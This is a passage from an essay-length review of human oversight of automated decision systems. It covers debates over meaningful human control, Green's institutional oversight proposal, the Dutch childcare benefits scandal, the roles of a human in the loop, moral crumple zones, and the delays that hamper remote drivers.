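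The National Academies (2022) reported that real-time information about what a system is doing significantly compensates for the performance people lose when they are out of the loop. Gaube and colleagues are cautious about how far design can go in general. They stress that transparency and explanations do not guarantee understanding, and they share Bainbridge's worry about lost expertise. They think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and that designers may have to build in limits before such a system runs.

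### Too strict or too loose

A standard for good design is useful only if some systems meet it and others do not. Critics doubt that meaningful human control is such a standard, because a strict reading seems to prohibit all autonomous systems and a loose one seems to permit any system.

Wood argues against strict readings, which he calls "bans in disguise". Article 36 wanted human control over each attack. Many systems that shoot down incoming missiles work without a person approving each shot, so this standard would rule out defences that armed forces have used for decades. A similar standard for cars would forbid automatic emergency braking, which helps because it does not wait for the driver.

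Wood also thinks the tracking condition is too strict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons could not meet it, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood answers with the example of a smart thermostat that keeps his office comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's condition, but Wood maintains that he still controls it and has merely forgotten a moral duty.

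In Wood's view, people can control a system by deciding in advance where, when and against what to use it. For example, an anti-tank weapon may be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) similarly counts measures taken beforehand as control, alongside control in real time.

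This is a reasonable account of how careful people use weapons, but Wood extends it to careless people. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and uses that control negligently. Otherwise, he argues, a gust of wind that moved a bullet would also remove meaningful control. But a marksman can allow for the wind, while someone firing blindly has no reason for hitting one thing rather than another. If blind firing counts as meaningful control, so does buying fraud software, choosing a threshold at random and never looking at the results. Wood's standard would then exclude little except systems that keep learning during use.

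Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a middle position between the two readings by applying the tracking condition to people and machines together. The thermostat does not need to detect the colleague's condition as long as Wood can turn up the heat when she arrives. In one version of his example, he can change the setting only early in the morning. If he learns of her condition at noon, neither he nor the thermostat can adjust the temperature for her that day, and his control over it no longer seems meaningful.

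On this reading, emergency braking could qualify if its engineers had worked out when a car should brake, tested the system, and could correct it when it braked wrongly. The imagined hiring system would not qualify, because nobody can tell whether it rejected an applicant for a good reason. But the standard has no threshold, so two honest auditors could disagree about a system between these cases, and a company that wanted to pass could choose the more lenient auditor.

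### What would refute the view

Defenders of the design view can easily protect it from evidence by saying, after any failure, that the design was not good enough. Shneiderman comes close to this when he writes that people should see deadly "human mistakes" as design failures. Anyone testing the view has to say beforehand which design counts as good.

To run such a test, the benefits office could first write down what the new arrangement includes, such as employment dates on the screen, twenty minutes per claim, training, and the authority to reject a flag without a manager's signature. It would then mix old claims into caseworkers' work, using claims whose correct outcome was already known from a thorough investigation. Managers could compare how many wrong flags caseworkers catch, and how many correct ones they reject, under the old and new arrangements. They could also compare both with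 the software working alone. The trial would have to last long enough for caseworkers' attention and skills to fade, perhaps a year or more.

The view would be seriously weakened if well-designed arrangements like this, in several kinds of work, caught no more errors than the ones they replaced, or if the improvement disappeared as the novelty wore off. It would also be much less appealing if the improvement took so many hours that the office could have done the work without the software. Failing to reach synergy would weaken it less, because an overseer who makes some mistakes may still prevent the worst harms.

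For the car, the decisive evidence would be whether trained drivers with the best available displays can take over in the time an emergency allows. If they cannot, engineers might build a car that stops safely by itself. That would be good design and could save many lives, but it would give the driver no more control in the emergency than she had before.

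## The view that control belongs to institutions

People who hold the institutional view want most of the responsibility for control to fall on the organisations and public bodies that decide how automated systems are built and used. The carmaker, not the driver, decides whether a car can stop safely by itself, and regulators decide whether it may use the road. In the benefits office, the caseworker's managers bought the fraud software, chose the score at which it flags a claim and set her daily target.

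Green (2022) studied the rules that governments had written and argued, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that control belongs to institutions. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, and calls his alternative "institutional oversight".

### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about controversial risk assessment tools in the United States. He sorted them by what they mainly call for.

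| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State requires meaningful human review of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition |

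These numbers describe his collection, not the world's laws. He assembled the collection partly from news stories and academic articles, and ten of the fourteen documents in the second group concern American tools for courts and child welfare.

Green first objects that people cannot do what the policies require. Limits on solely automated decisions change little, because a person already signs off on most high-stakes government decisions, and agencies can escape the limits through quasi-automation, as Wagner pointed out. Policies that rely on discretion assume that people know when to disagree with an algorithm, but in most of the studies Green reviewed, they did not. Policies that require meaningful input never define it, but they suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that most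 officials in high-stakes settings can already disagree, but this has not led to better results, and that the other two conditions are very hard to meet.

He also mentions contrary evidence from an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overruled many of a screening tool's errors.

Green's other objection is that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any sentence,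 and if it may change one, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system.

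He also argues that even excellent overseers would do some harm, because critics find it harder to oppose a system that has a reliable check. This is persuasive for systems that people object to even when the systems are accurate, such as mass surveillance. It is less persuasive for fraud-detection software, because people would have less reason to oppose it if caseworkers did catch its errors.

### Justification before approval

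Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision would first write a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable and giving evidence that any overseers can do their job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm.

The agency would first ask whether the use crosses a red line, meaning it is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. Police facial recognition is one of his examples. If the use is permissible, the algorithm's role depends on how much the decision relies on discretion and how much trust the algorithm deserves. Discretion here means judgement about a particular person's circumstances. How much trust the algorithm deserves depends on rigorous tests of its accuracy and fairness at this task, openness about its code and training data, and how much harm a mistake would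 do.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm deserves trust | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |
| The algorithm does not deserve trust | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

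Much depends on how the agency describes its decision. Checking whether a claimant's reported income matches his tax record takes almost no discretion, but deciding whether a mismatch is fraud or an honest mistake takes a good deal. Managers who want the software could describe the caseworker's job as checking records when it is really judging mismatches, which is one reason to let outsiders read the report.

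Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would have to test them together. He suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency would then keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff overrule the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another. Until an agency shows that its overseers are effective, he wants everyone to assume they are not. He found no existing policy that required such tests before use.

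A short experiment could still mislead. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people who get used to a helpful system become worse at noticing even its obvious errors. He therefore wants agencies to test reviewers after repeated exposure to a system, and to watch for over-reliance once it is in use. He welcomes the inventories and impact assessments that states such as Maryland and Texas are introducing, but fears that policymakers may take a reviewer's presence as proof that the reviewer is exercising judgement.

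Green models the approval stage on existing procedures. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. A department publishes a report on the proposed uses, impacts and governance, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, accept comments and explain how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether agencies have done so.

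### Using only tools that beat people

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have reluctantly come to favour a stricter rule. Under this rule, nobody should use an automated tool for a high-stakes or safety-critical decision unless the tool makes that decision significantly better than people do.

The reasoning is that people watch an unreliable tool closely because they expect it to fail, but come to trust one that is nearly always right and stop checking it. Training does little to prevent this. The most dangerous tools are therefore those that are reliable enough to earn trust but still make serious mistakes. Once a tool makes far fewer mistakes than a skilled person, it matters much less that nobody checks it.

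The rule has an exception for tools that are plainly imperfect. Users stay alert to the tools' mistakes, and such a tool can help if it draws on more information than a person can process. One example is software that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending from a large database. The judge still has to assess the risk herself and treat the estimate as a second opinion. This exception calls for caution because she may start to defer to the tool as it improves.

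Supporters of the rule prefer to split a decision into parts. Software handles the parts it does almost perfectly, without supervision. People do the rest themselves, which gives them work that keeps them attentive. If people and software are about equally good at a part, they can take turns, which helps people keep their skills. The arrangement resembles the Fitts list, except that no person watches over the machine's share.

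New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, planned a system along these lines in 2018. The insurer receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. Under the plan, software would accept simple claims, such as a cut that needed stitches, and pass all the others to staff. The software could not reject anyone. If it made a mistake, the insurer might pay a claim it should have refused, or a claimant might have to go through the ordinary process.

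The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because a tool can be better than people and still be far from perfect. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stop ten of every hundred payments they review, and the software would wrongly stop five. If caseworkers defer to the software, five people in every hundred still lose their money and nobody notices. A good average can also hide much worse results for some groups than for others.

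### Three layers of oversight

The institutional view can still include a person who reviews single outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight, using the example of a hospital where AI reads scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, a designer monitors the AI's performance over many scans and retrains it if its accuracy declines. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the hospital's legal and contractual duties, and may order retraining after reading reports from patients.

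These people depend on one another. A radiologist who keeps seeing an AI make the same mistake can correct each report but may be unable to retrain the AI. The designer can retrain it but may not hear of the mistake unless the radiologist reports it. Splitting up the work can also mean that nobody acts on a problem. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

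Some failures can't be seen by looking at one output at a time. Gaube and colleagues give the example of unfairness between groups. Suppose the benefits office's software processes 2,000 claims from honest people in a month, half of them citizens and half non-citizens. If it wrongly flags 20 of the citizens and 80 of the non-citizens, its error rate is 2 percent for citizens and 8 percent for non-citizens.

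When the caseworker clears a non-citizen whose job ended in May, she can tell from his file that this flag was wrong, but not that honest non-citizens are four times as likely as honest citizens to be flagged.

By the end of the month she may notice that she has cleared 80 non-citizens and only 20 citizens. This doesn't show that the software treats non-citizens worse, because she sees only the flagged claims. If 4,000 honest non-citizens and 1,000 honest citizens had claimed, the software would have wrongly flagged 2 percent of each group. To compare the rates, an auditor would need figures on the claims that weren't flagged, a record of which group each claimant belongs to, and a way to find out who was honest, such as a thorough investigation of a random sample.

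Even if reviewers cleared every wrong flag, the system would still be unfair, because non-citizens would have to wait for a review four times as often as citizens. Only someone who can change the software or its threshold can prevent that.

Auditors can also find such bias by testing the software directly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients for risk. Its experiment showed that the model systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups.

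### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A Dutch system used to check childcare benefit claims discriminated for years, although people made every final decision. The tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over a missing signature or a late payment, and demanded large sums back at once. Some families lost their homes, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines one part of the scandal, a risk classification model, and stresses that harsh rules and rigid officials did much of the damage.

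From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency ran this model every month on new and amended applications for childcare and housing benefit. The agency sent the highest-scoring applications to staff, who checked them against the legal requirements and made the decisions. By Baum and Laux's definition, the staff were in the loop for every decision about a benefit, but they had no part in the model's selection of applications to check.

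They could not find out the reason for that choice either. According to Amnesty International, civil servants had no access to the information behind an applicant's score, and the model changed on its own as it learned. It used citizenship as a factor and gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. A reviewer who knew this might have objected, but she could not have removed citizenship from the model.

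The benefits agency later studied how its staff had treated the people the model selected, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. The agency compared 1,200 of these applications with 1,200 that it had checked for other reasons, and found no sign that staff treated those selected by the model more harshly.

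Two outside professors reviewed the comparison's design and results, but its scope was narrow. The agency did not judge whether the model had selected the right people or whether staff had decided correctly, and its comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable. Equal treatment could also mean that both groups were treated badly. Among the childcare claimants in the model's sample, 221 did not fully answer a letter asking for information, and the agency sent only 71 of them a reminder. In the comparison group, it reminded 14 out of 197. When staff sent no reminder, they went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit.

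The sampled files contained no information about nationality, so nobody could have found the discrimination by reading them. An analysis of the whole selected group in 2022 revealed it. People who were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch nationality often appeared in that group, partly because of a second indicator linked to the citizen service number.

The government has since acknowledged that it applied the rules too strictly, so a reduced benefit is weak evidence that the claimant had done anything wrong. A model could therefore work badly even if staff correct more than half of the claims it selects. Amnesty International adds that the tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to take money whether or not an accusation was correct. A reviewer could not have changed that incentive, even by being more generous in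 individual cases.

The two accounts differ on how selection alone affected people's benefits. Amnesty International writes that the authorities suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected. The agency says that it delayed payment only on new applications and kept paying existing recipients the old amount while staff checked a change.

### Whether institutions do better

The Dutch scandal supports the institutional view, since the worst decisions came from above the reviewers, but it also shows how badly institutions can fail. The tax authorities did not assess the risks to human rights before using the model. Amnesty International blames the failure to stop them on fragmented supervision, a lack of binding oversight and the authorities' secrecy. In July 2020, more than seven years after the model's first run, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the use of nationality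 was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authorities abandoned the model for good that month.

Green's procedure might have helped by making the tax authorities name citizenship as a factor in a public document in 2013, but it might not have stopped them. Parliamentary papers that year already mentioned the model as a measure against fraud, and politicians had been calling for tougher enforcement since the 1980s. An elected body that wants to look tough on fraud may well approve a system that harms non-citizens, who cannot vote in national elections. Public approval is therefore a weak safeguard unless courts and regulators can overturn it.

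Approval would also take time, because an agency would have to run its experiments, write its report, and wait for comments or a vote. Green does not estimate how long this would take. The delay would protect people from bad systems but also postpone the benefits of good ones. If new software could approve honest claims in a day instead of a month, claimants would keep waiting a month for approval while the agency reviewed the software. Green reduces this problem by reserving the procedure for high-stakes uses.

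Changes to the software are a harder problem because both of his stages come before an agency adopts an algorithm. A council could approve one version, and the agency could be running a very different one six years later. Amnesty International wants governments to ban algorithms that keep learning during use from decisions with legal effects. A milder solution would be to require new approval whenever an agency adds a factor or the error rates move beyond a set limit.

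Like the manager's monthly adjustment of the threshold, an institution's correction comes too late for a claimant whose payment has already stopped. He can ask for a review, but Green points out that this puts the burden on him after the harm has happened, and that many people lack the knowledge or the means to do it. In the Dutch case, staff cut or stopped the benefit in well over half of nearly 93,000 selected applications, but the benefits agency counted 3,700 objections, equal to about 4 percent of those applications.

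To help such a claimant sooner, the office needs a caseworker with the time, records and authority to clear his flag. Green's proposal allows this if the office has first tested whether caseworkers in that position can tell a wrong flag from a correct one.

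## The view that a human decider matters even when few errors are caught

Suppose the benefits office tests its caseworkers and finds that they clear only a few of the wrong flags, and that the software would make only slightly more mistakes on its own. Some people would still want a caseworker to decide whether a payment stops, because they think the office owes a claimant more than an accurate answer.

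### What people want besides accuracy

One argument is that an office violates a person's dignity when it lets software decide something important about them, because this treats them as a bundle of data. The argument has particular force in Europe, where, as the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones observed in 2017, people insist on classing a human in the loop as a fundamental right. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) separates two versions of it. In the strong version, a person's presence is itself a mark of respect, while in the weaker one the person has to do something that makes the decision less dehumanising, such as listening to the claimant. The weaker version is more convincing, because a caseworker's approval is no more respectful than an automated decision if the caseworker never opened the file.

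Another reason is that a person can consider the individual case. The computer scientist Reuben Binns calls this individual justice, the idea that someone should assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from earlier ones. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion. The estimate may be right for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. In the benefits office, the software may correctly report that a claimant declared his income late, but somebody still has to decide whether to excuse him because his mother was dying that month.

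The drawback of this attention is that people who can make exceptions also make them for bad reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile court judges who, on average, gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost.

People also want someone to hear their reasons and objections. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes they no longer checked. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No person was involved at any point. An audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped, and reviewers who are wrong nearly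 half the time are a weak safeguard. But a claimant who could reach a reviewer could at least tell someone that he had never seen the questionnaire.

Having a person hear a case may not be enough if a machine decides it. The US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* that the official who hears a case must be the one who decides it. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies this rule to automated courts and concludes that people should not merely gather data for machines that have the real authority.

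Finally, people want someone to answer for the result by giving reasons for it and accepting the consequences if it was wrong. The tracing condition for meaningful human control has a similar aim. Crootof and colleagues think a person can fairly bear this responsibility if she has real control over the final decision.

### How much human involvement people want

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults on who should make seven kinds of decision, including granting loans, choosing candidates for job interviews, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. The first survey was in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and the second was in the summer of 2023. The table shows the average answers across the seven decisions, leaving out the few people who said they did not know.

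| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI, with a person who always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30% | 26% |
| A person, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| A person, without AI | 18% | 26% |

The answers depended heavily on the decision. In 2023, about 40 percent wanted no AI at all in the decisions with the greatest impact, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a patient's therapy. People accepted AI much more readily for detecting fake news.

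The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, and people may answer differently now that they have used much more capable systems. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. Swiss opinion moved the other way over those 17 months.

The survey also did not ask people for their reasons. Someone who wants a doctor to make the diagnosis may value the doctor's attention, or may think that AI makes more mistakes. Respondents could not choose a person who signs without reading, because the option that left the decision to AI included someone who always checks the decision. The answers are therefore evidence that people want an overseer who checks decisions, but they give little indication of whether people would settle for one who only signs them.

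A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But their judgment depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had compiled it. A claimant may therefore care less about whether a person decides his case than about the data used to decide it.

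### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might put a person in the loop, and note that lawmakers rarely say which one they have in mind. The paper also describes what some of these roles require. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them, but not the power to alter them. Someone who is there to take the blame may need no power at all. The last column of the table extends this reasoning to the other roles.

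| Role | What the person is for | If she corrects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors and bias, and fitting the result to the circumstances | The role fails |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system in an emergency | It survives only if she could act when the emergency came |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | It survives if she understands how the software reached its result |
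| Dignitary | Showing respect for the person the decision affects | It survives only on the strong version of the argument |
| Accountability | Answering for the result | She can still take the blame, but fairly only if she could have changed the result |
| Stand-in | Showing that somebody did something about the risk | It survives |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | It survives as long as decisions wait for her |
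| Warm body | Keeping a job | It survives |
| Interface | Helping people to use the system | It survives |

The roles a human can most easily fill without catching errors do the least for the claimant. A person in the "stand-in" role reassures the public. Keeping someone on as a "warm body" protects an employee, which may be a worthy aim but doesn't help the claimant. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals often present the protection of their jobs as a concern about errors. If errors are the real concern, a better algorithm might be the answer.

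The delay caused by requiring a signature can still help a claimant. If every decision to stop a payment has to wait three days for a caseworker to sign it, he has three more days to send in his dismissal letter, even if the caseworker never reads the file.

### The moral crumple zone

The strongest objection to keeping a human decider even when she catches few errors is that she may be there to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system and the people behind it.

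Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship had a new navigation system that was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The type showing which station was steering the ship was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy blamed the captain and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

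People can blame the operator even when nobody planned for that. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink describes simulation studies of automated driving in which participants said the driver was responsible for an accident even when they knew that nobody could reasonably hold him responsible. An organisation that puts someone at the wheel can therefore expect the public to blame that person first.

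An organization can also gain from saying that a person is involved in its decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to the vague environmental claims known as greenwashing. They note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. This resembles the loophole that Wagner found in data protection law.

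This objection applies most strongly to the wish for someone to answer for the result. An office can meet this wish cheaply by appointing a caseworker, giving her three minutes per claim and putting her name on the letter. Caseworkers with little control are also the easiest to replace, so the office can dismiss one after a scandal and keep using the same software.

### Three ways to involve a person

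In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to describe how much a person can change the outcome of an automated process. They adapt the oracle machine, a theoretical program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the outside source is a person. They call a question *real* if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. If the possible results are the same whatever the person answers, the question is only for show.

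They then distinguish three arrangements:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the program asks no real questions. The person can stop it but cannot otherwise affect the result.
- **Endpoint action:** the program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result.
- **Involved interaction:** the program asks more than one real question, possibly with no fixed limit, and works on each answer before asking the next.

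A route planner, for example, could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult her throughout about where to go, when to leave and how often to stop.

The definitions make it harder for a company to pass off a pointless click as human control, but they describe only what a person could change in principle. A route planner that asks a driver twenty yes-or-no questions gives her mathematically the same choice as a list of 2^20 (over a million) routes, though she can answer the questions and could never read the whole list. Chiodo and colleagues therefore combine the definitions with a list of practical failures, such as faulty software, confusing displays, tired staff and unreasonable laws.

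The word "trivial" can also mislead. By this definition, a caseworker who can only block the software from stopping a payment is a trivial monitor, because all she can do is halt the process, even though that is the power that matters to the claimant. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a system can be crucial for safety.

They recommend involved interaction where possible, because each real question shows a person something about what the program is doing and lets that person use their judgement. In the benefits office, the software might ask whether the claimant's job had ended, recalculate, and then ask whether he had a good reason for reporting late.

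The drawback is that responsibility becomes harder to assign. Everyone can see what the caseworker decided if she answers one question at the end, but if she answers fifteen, nobody may know which answer led to the mistake, even with a full record. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. An office could reduce the problem by rerunning the claim with one answer changed to see whether the payment would still have stopped. This would not settle every case, because a different early answer might have changed her later ones.

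Their warning against scapegoating applies to all three arrangements. Their example is the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying her. It warned the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left, about as fast as a person can react. The driver was held criminally liable, but Uber was not. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. But Uber had chosen the software, the late warning and a job that required her to watch a road for long stretches with nothing else to do.

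Chiodo and colleagues want courts to avoid putting all the blame on the person unless she acted maliciously or with serious negligence. They suggest following British cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure caused the disease, so the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. A similar rule for automated decisions would split the cost of a mistake among the software company, the office and possibly the caseworker, but the claimant would have to pursue each of them for partial payment. Parliament soon changed the asbestos rule for that reason, letting a victim recover everything from one employer.

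### Just culture

Aviation has another way of assigning responsibility, known as just culture. Organisations do not punish pilots, air traffic controllers or mechanics for mistakes that are understandable given their training and experience, but they do punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. EU law on reporting aviation incidents has defined just culture in roughly these terms since 2014.

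The main purpose of waiving punishment is to find out what goes wrong, since people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

The psychologist James Reason recommended a test for whether a person deserves blame: ask whether other competent people in the same position would have done the same. The benefits office could apply it by giving a wrongly flagged claim to ten other caseworkers, with the same screen and the same three minutes. If eight of them also approve the flag, the fault lies mainly with the screen or the target. The test would not automatically excuse the Uber driver, because many people would lose concentration on an uneventful drive but fewer would watch a video.

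Just culture protects the caseworker, and the office learns more from her reports than from firing her. But it does not by itself make anyone accountable to the claimant. Aviation also has investigators who are independent of the airlines and can publish what they find about management. Without similar investigators, an office that stopped blaming its caseworkers might hold nobody responsible.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

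In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right when the state gives someone a benefit or imposes a burden: that people are more accurate overall, that individuals need to take part and offer reasons, that machines neither reason nor treat people as individuals, and that automated decisions harm society more widely. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and he would often demand a better machine instead of a human decider.

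He thinks machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do. He points to Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped it under pressure from residents, and the people who replaced it found defective pipes far less often. He also doubts that human decisions are easier to explain, because we cannot see into other people's minds either and judges cannot always say how they reached a conclusion.

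Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 of every 100 people with a score of 70 percent have the predicted outcome. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and equality. A claimant could challenge the fraud software in court as badly made or discriminatory, without having to show that a person should have decided his case.

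Huq is wary of individual appeals for a related reason. In the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that the parents who object to low grades are mostly wealthy, and that the grades are mostly right. Suppose software gives 100 students low grades and ten of them deserved better. Thirty families appeal, including five of the ten. A lenient panel raises 20 grades, including all five that were wrong. This corrects five mistakes but adds 15, so the total rises from ten to 20. He therefore wants reviews to look at how well the tool works overall.

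This is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, but it does not help a claimant whom a generally accurate system has wrongly flagged. If he can only challenge the software's overall performance, he will lose, even though his dismissal letter would quickly settle the matter.

Huq also supports human decisions in more cases than his title suggests. He would not let machines decide when nothing measurable predicts the outcome that matters, or when the decision involves a moral judgement, such as whether the office should excuse a late report from a man whose mother was dying.

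Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that software relies too much on what it can count, which can change the nature of the decision. But they think people often review an algorithm's output badly. Their argument is therefore a better reason for letting a caseworker decide some claims herself than for having her check the software's answers.

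### What a person without power can offer

A caseworker who cannot change a decision can still help a claimant. If she understands the software, she can tell him, for example, that his payment stopped because the June figures do not match, and say which document to send. She can also break bad news more kindly than a form letter would. But she must make clear that she cannot change the decision, or he may spend the time he has to appeal trying to persuade her.

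Attention to his circumstances and a proper hearing require more, because what he says is supposed to be able to affect the decision. Fair accountability also requires more, for the reasons Elish gives. On the weaker and more convincing version of the dignity argument, respect depends on these things too.

The caseworker's power over a decision can be partial. The office could let the caseworker delay a decision for two weeks and send it to a manager, who would have to reply in writing. The claimant's objection would then reach someone who can act on it, and the manager's name would be on any refusal.

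A human decider can give claimants a real hearing even if she rarely changes a decision. Suppose she hears 50 claimants in a month and changes two decisions. The other 48 have also had a real hearing, as long as she would have changed their decisions if they had given her a good enough reason.

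## Can a person take over in time?

A caseworker can take a whole day to consider what a claimant has told her, but someone who has to take control of a moving vehicle has only seconds. Bainbridge and Wagner argue against human oversight partly because a person can do so little in that time. Researchers have timed people in this position for decades, first remote operators of machines and later drivers of partly automated cars.

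### Steering from a distance

Remote driving on Earth also involves a delay, though a much shorter one than the delay that ruled out steering by hand on the moon. The camera video takes time to reach the driver, and her commands take time to reach the car. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research for the US Army. In one simulator experiment, a delay of 170 milliseconds made drivers control their vehicle significantly worse. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.4 metres in that time. In a pointing task, raising the delay from 8 to 225 milliseconds made movements take 64 percent longer and more than tripled the errors. When the delay exceeds about a second, operators tend to give up continuous control and make one small movement at a time, waiting to see the result of each. This works for a robot arm but not for a car in traffic.

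A varying delay can do more harm than a longer constant one, presumably because people can learn to allow for a constant delay. Operators who cannot predict the delay often steer too far or send the same command several times.

Remote operators also see too little, because the camera shows only part of the surroundings and they have to remember the rest. During the search at the World Trade Center in 2001, a robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator could not tell from the video what was wrong. Video also makes depth and slopes hard to judge. Operators at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico had accidents with remote vehicles because evenly sloping ground looked level on their screens.

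Equipment has improved since then, but people who drive remotely for a living still describe similar problems. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 of them at five companies and interviewed four for *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?* Eleven of the 16 found remote driving more stressful than driving from inside the vehicle, and none found it less stressful. They usually felt comfortable after six to eight weeks, although one said the adjustment took up to six months. Delay remained their biggest difficulty. The vehicle can stop itself if the connection fails, but the driver may feel "completely disempowered" until the connection returns. Researchers have built displays that predict the vehicle's response before the delayed video arrives. One of these displays cut collisions by four-fifths in an experiment, but most companies do not seem to use them.

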